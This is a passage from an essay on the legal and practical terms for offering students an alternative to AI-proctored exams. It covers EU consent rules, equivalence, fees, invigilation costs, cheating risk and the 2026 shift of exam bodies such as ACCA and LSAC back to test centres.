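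The European Data Protection Board interpreted this in its *Opinion 08/2024 on Valid Consent in the Context of Consent or Pay* (2024), which considers an alternative equivalent in principle if it differs from the original only as much as removing the data processing requires. The opinion covers only large online platforms that ask for consent to behavioural advertising, but the idea applies well to exams. If a university stops measuring a student's face, somebody has to check the student's identity in another way, but nothing else about the exam has to change. A later date or a different format would need a separate justification, such as a full exam hall.

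Equivalence therefore requires the same credit and a date close enough to the original that the student doesn't have to postpone later courses or graduation. Bavaria's requirement that both exams fall in the same exam period should achieve this for most students. Its emergency rule is weaker because, if an epidemic leaves too few places for the in-person exam, universities may make students wait for the next one, giving priority mainly to those furthest through their degree. The regulation rules out any disadvantage under exam law, but a student who has to wait could still lose a job that starts in September.

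The alternative shouldn't be better than the AI-proctored exam either. Open edX, a platform for online courses, has a setting, off by default, that lets learners refuse proctoring. According to Open edX's *Allow Opting Out of Proctored Exams*, learners who opt out also escape the time limit. Some would surely refuse the software just to get more time, and their classmates could fairly complain.

Deciding how far a student should have to travel is harder. The LSAT, an American admission test for law schools, moved almost entirely to test centres in August 2026. According to *LSAT Remote Testing and Distance Exceptions*, LSAC, which runs the test, considers requests to test remotely from people in the United States and Canada who live more than 180 miles or three hours' drive from a centre with space. LSAC wants nearly everyone in a centre, so it has little reason to be generous with exceptions.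 If it makes them for longer journeys, a university can hardly call such journeys reasonable.

A shorter journey may still be unreasonable, though. A student who has five exams in a semester and drives three hours each way would lose most of a day to each exam, even if the university paid for the petrol.

Students also shouldn't attract suspicion by refusing. At Wright State, Conestoga and Morris, they have to tell the lecturer they are opting out, and the lecturer probably also marks the exam. Wright State says lecturers who suspect students of abusing the opt-out should consult their department chair. This is a sensible precaution against students switching to a later sitting to hear the questions from friends, but a nervous student could easily take it as a warning. An exams office could avoid this by asking every student to choose a format, much as the Open University of Catalonia now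 makes everyone choose an identity check.

Finally, students have to hear about the software early enough to choose. How much notice the university needs from them depends on what it has to arrange. Wright State evidently considers 24 hours enough for a campus exam, while Morris's ten business days may be fair if a test site in another town has to find a seat. Students who miss Wright State's deadline must use the software or accept a zero, an incomplete or a similar grade, unless the lecturer makes an exception. A European university that relied on consent couldn't be so strict, because people can withdraw consent at any time. It would need a late option, such as a resit that doesn't count as a second attempt.

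### Charging students who refuse

*Meta* is weak support for a university that wants to charge for a human invigilator. The court didn't explain when a fee is necessary or how much is appropriate, and a university's position differs from Facebook's. Meta earns money from personalised advertising, so a fee can replace the income it loses when users refuse tracking. A university doesn't earn anything from a face template. The software saves it money on supervision, which students or taxpayers have normally already paid for. At most, this would justify charging the difference in cost between an invigilator and the software.

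The unequal power between a university and its students is a bigger obstacle. In the same judgment, reproduced in FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), the court held that a company's dominant position doesn't in itself prevent users from consenting validly, but it is an important factor, and the company must prove that consent was free. This fits the view that unequal power creates a strong presumption against consent rather than an absolute bar.

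That presumption is hard to rebut if refusing costs money, because the EDPB expects proof that refusing has no "adverse consequences at all", and even a small fee is one.

The Board is particularly wary of services that attract users for free and start charging once leaving has become difficult. A campus university does something similar if it has always held free hall exams and then charges third-year students who want one. Meta asked an EU court to annul the Board's opinion and lost in 2025, according to Ísland.is' *The Court of Justice of the European Union rejects the claims* (2025).

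No published court decision has applied *Meta* to an exam fee. The paper *Pay or Consent Models in Europe* considers whether pay-or-consent rules should be the same for all online services or depend on the imbalance of power. If they depend on power, universities should face some of the strictest rules. So the duty to offer an equivalent alternative extends quite easily to education, but the permission to charge for it mostly doesn't.

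Some American universities charge for the software instead. University of Hawaii students who choose the online service ProctorU pay for it, while the university's own testing centres are free, according to UH's *Information for Students*. UW-Green Bay's *Online Test Proctoring Policy* lets the university charge for an online tool but not for in-person supervision by the instructor. These prices put no pressure on anyone to accept monitoring, but they are unfair to students who need to stay at home because of a disability. Universities should waive the fee for them.

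Carleton University gives students abroad the opposite incentive. Its distance exam service charges 192 Canadian dollars for an exam taken outside Canada, but $107.25 if the student uses the university's proctoring software, according to Carleton's *Service Cost*. A student abroad who prefers a test centre pays $84.75 more, and perhaps the centre's own fee as well. Carleton may just be passing on the cost of arranging exams abroad, but the student still has a financial reason to accept the software at every exam.

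### An exam room, a test centre or a webcam

The best exam setting for a student who objects to AI proctoring depends on what they object to. A paper exam in an ordinary room with an invigilator is the safest choice because it needs no camera or software.

A test centre may be closer to home, but it often involves some electronic monitoring. *Proctoring Services*, from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, describes trained staff who watch up to 40 students at a time, both directly and with software that displays their screens. Conestoga's test centre uses monitored college computers. Few students would object to an invigilator seeing an exam on a university computer. But a centre run by an outside company could have its own cameras or identity checks, so the university should find out what they record before offering the centre as a way to avoid biometric processing.

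Live supervision by webcam still puts a camera in the student's home, and it removes automated judgement only if no software flags the student in the background. It can also be intrusive. At the University of New England in Australia, where live online supervision is the default, students need a mirror or a phone to show the supervisor the edges of their screen, and the supervisor reports absences from the camera, including unapproved toilet breaks, as possible misconduct. According to UNE's *Examinations*, the university offers another assessment only to students who can't reasonably be expected to sit the exam online.

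UM-Dearborn's *Proctoring in Digital Courses* warns that staff supervision over Zoom has many of the same problems as commercial online proctoring, including privacy, unequal access and stress. Bavaria's ban on recording and on extra room monitoring removes some of the intrusion.

### Costs and distant students

Human invigilators are a significant expense for a university that examines thousands of students, but the cost per student depends mostly on how many share a room. Suppose an invigilator earns $30 an hour and works three hours for a two-hour exam, for a total of $90. That is $2.25 per student in a room of 40, but $30 per student if the room is used only by three students who object to AI proctoring.

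Charging the three objectors $30 each would make refusal expensive, while spreading the $90 over a course of 300 students would cost 30 cents per student. These figures leave out the room and the administration, which may cost more than the invigilator. The university could also seat objectors from several courses together. The expense of examining everyone in person therefore seems a poor argument against doing it for a few. Greensboro's lab is free for the university's own students, and Wichita State University lists free group exams on campus among its alternatives to online proctoring.

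For students who live far away, the university can send the exam to an invigilator near them. According to UC Berkeley's *Online courses requiring an in person or proctored final exam*, some online summer courses end with an in-person exam, and students who can't come may ask to sit it elsewhere with a qualified person watching the whole session. The University of North Dakota tells students in one distance course that they and their invigilator must be in the same place. Green Bay's list of possible sites includes libraries and other colleges.

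These arrangements show that in-person supervision is possible in distance teaching, but they don't suit everyone. A student on a remote farm, or one who can't leave a sick parent, may be unable to reach even a local library. For them the realistic alternative is a human invigilator by webcam, with a manual identity check and no recording. If they object to any camera at home, the university may have to design a different assessment, which will be harder to make equivalent.

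### Whether cheats would opt out

Lecturers may worry that the students who refuse the software will be the ones who plan to cheat. Whether this is a problem depends on what those students are offered instead. Cheating would normally be harder in an exam room than in front of a webcam, because a webcam shows only what is in front of it, while an invigilator can walk behind a student, notice a phone on their lap and look closely at their glasses.

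The LSAT gives some evidence for this. About 60% of candidates took the January 2026 test in person, according to WTOP's *The LSAT Moves to In-Person Only* (2026). GradPilot's *Is Remote Testing Ending?*, an article on an admissions website, cites LSAC data showing that remote candidates were about 40% of test takers but accounted for most of the scores LSAC held back over integrity concerns. If those figures are right, remote candidates were more than 1.5 times as likely as in-person candidates to have a score held. This doesn't suggest that cheats prefer test centres, although a held score doesn't prove cheating and remote monitoring may simply raise more alarms.

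The worry about cheating is much more reasonable when the alternative is unsupervised. Conestoga's instructors may set a different assignment, and Seneca recommends replacing proctored exams with take-home exams, projects or reflections. AI can now do much of this work, so a student who wants to cheat might well refuse the software to get an essay instead. The lecturer could add a short conversation about the essay, though this would take more staff time.

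UM-Dearborn considers webcam supervision very time-consuming for one student at a time and often ineffective for several at once. A university that wants to prevent cheating should therefore first offer students who object to AI proctoring a seat in an exam room, and use webcam supervision mainly for those who can't get there.

### The return to exam halls in 2026

Some exam bodies have given up most remote testing because of cheating. ACCA, a global accounting body, has held its scheduled exams in centres since March 2026, except in countries where it has no centres. Scottish Financial News' *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards* reports that its chief executive, Helen Brand, said ACCA made the change because cheating methods, particularly those using AI, had outpaced online safeguards. ABA Journal's *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating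 scandal* reports that the LSAT's move followed a scandal over cheating services in mainland China. Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring* notes that some instructors at the US college have introduced handwritten, in-person exams because of generative AI, and that the college has allowed instructors to supervise exams only since June 2024.

This weakens the case for compulsory AI proctoring. Data protection law requires an intrusive measure to be suitable for its purpose, and a university will find that harder to show if experienced exam bodies no longer trust remote supervision. A university that reopens its exam halls can also offer an alternative more easily, since it has seats for students who object.

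But the change leaves some students worse off. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* acknowledges that students who prefer to sit exams at home will be disappointed, though the vast majority already used centres. PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn* reports complaints that Devon and Cornwall have no centre and Northern Ireland only one, and that one student must make a 280-mile round trip. ACCA supports disabled students within its centres, while LSAC still allows remote tests for certain disabilities. Human invigilators watch LSAC's remaining remote candidates in real time.

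Students can use AI to cheat in exam halls too. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026), an assessment expert warned in September 2026 that wearable AI had dealt traditional exams a death blow, and described a case in New Zealand as "the tip of the iceberg". North-West University already bans smart glasses in online exams, but the expert doubted that bans would solve the problem. An invigilator in the room can at least ask to see suspicious glasses, which are difficult to check through a webcam.

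Some university leaders oppose a general return to exam halls. Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, called a push for in-person assessment the "worst thing" universities could do in response to AI. Her comment followed guidance from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator. According to Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), the objection is that such exams test students' skills poorly.

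Universities need to provide human-invigilated seats only for students who object to AI proctoring, and few students at Delft asked for one. Coate may still be right about how most students should be assessed.
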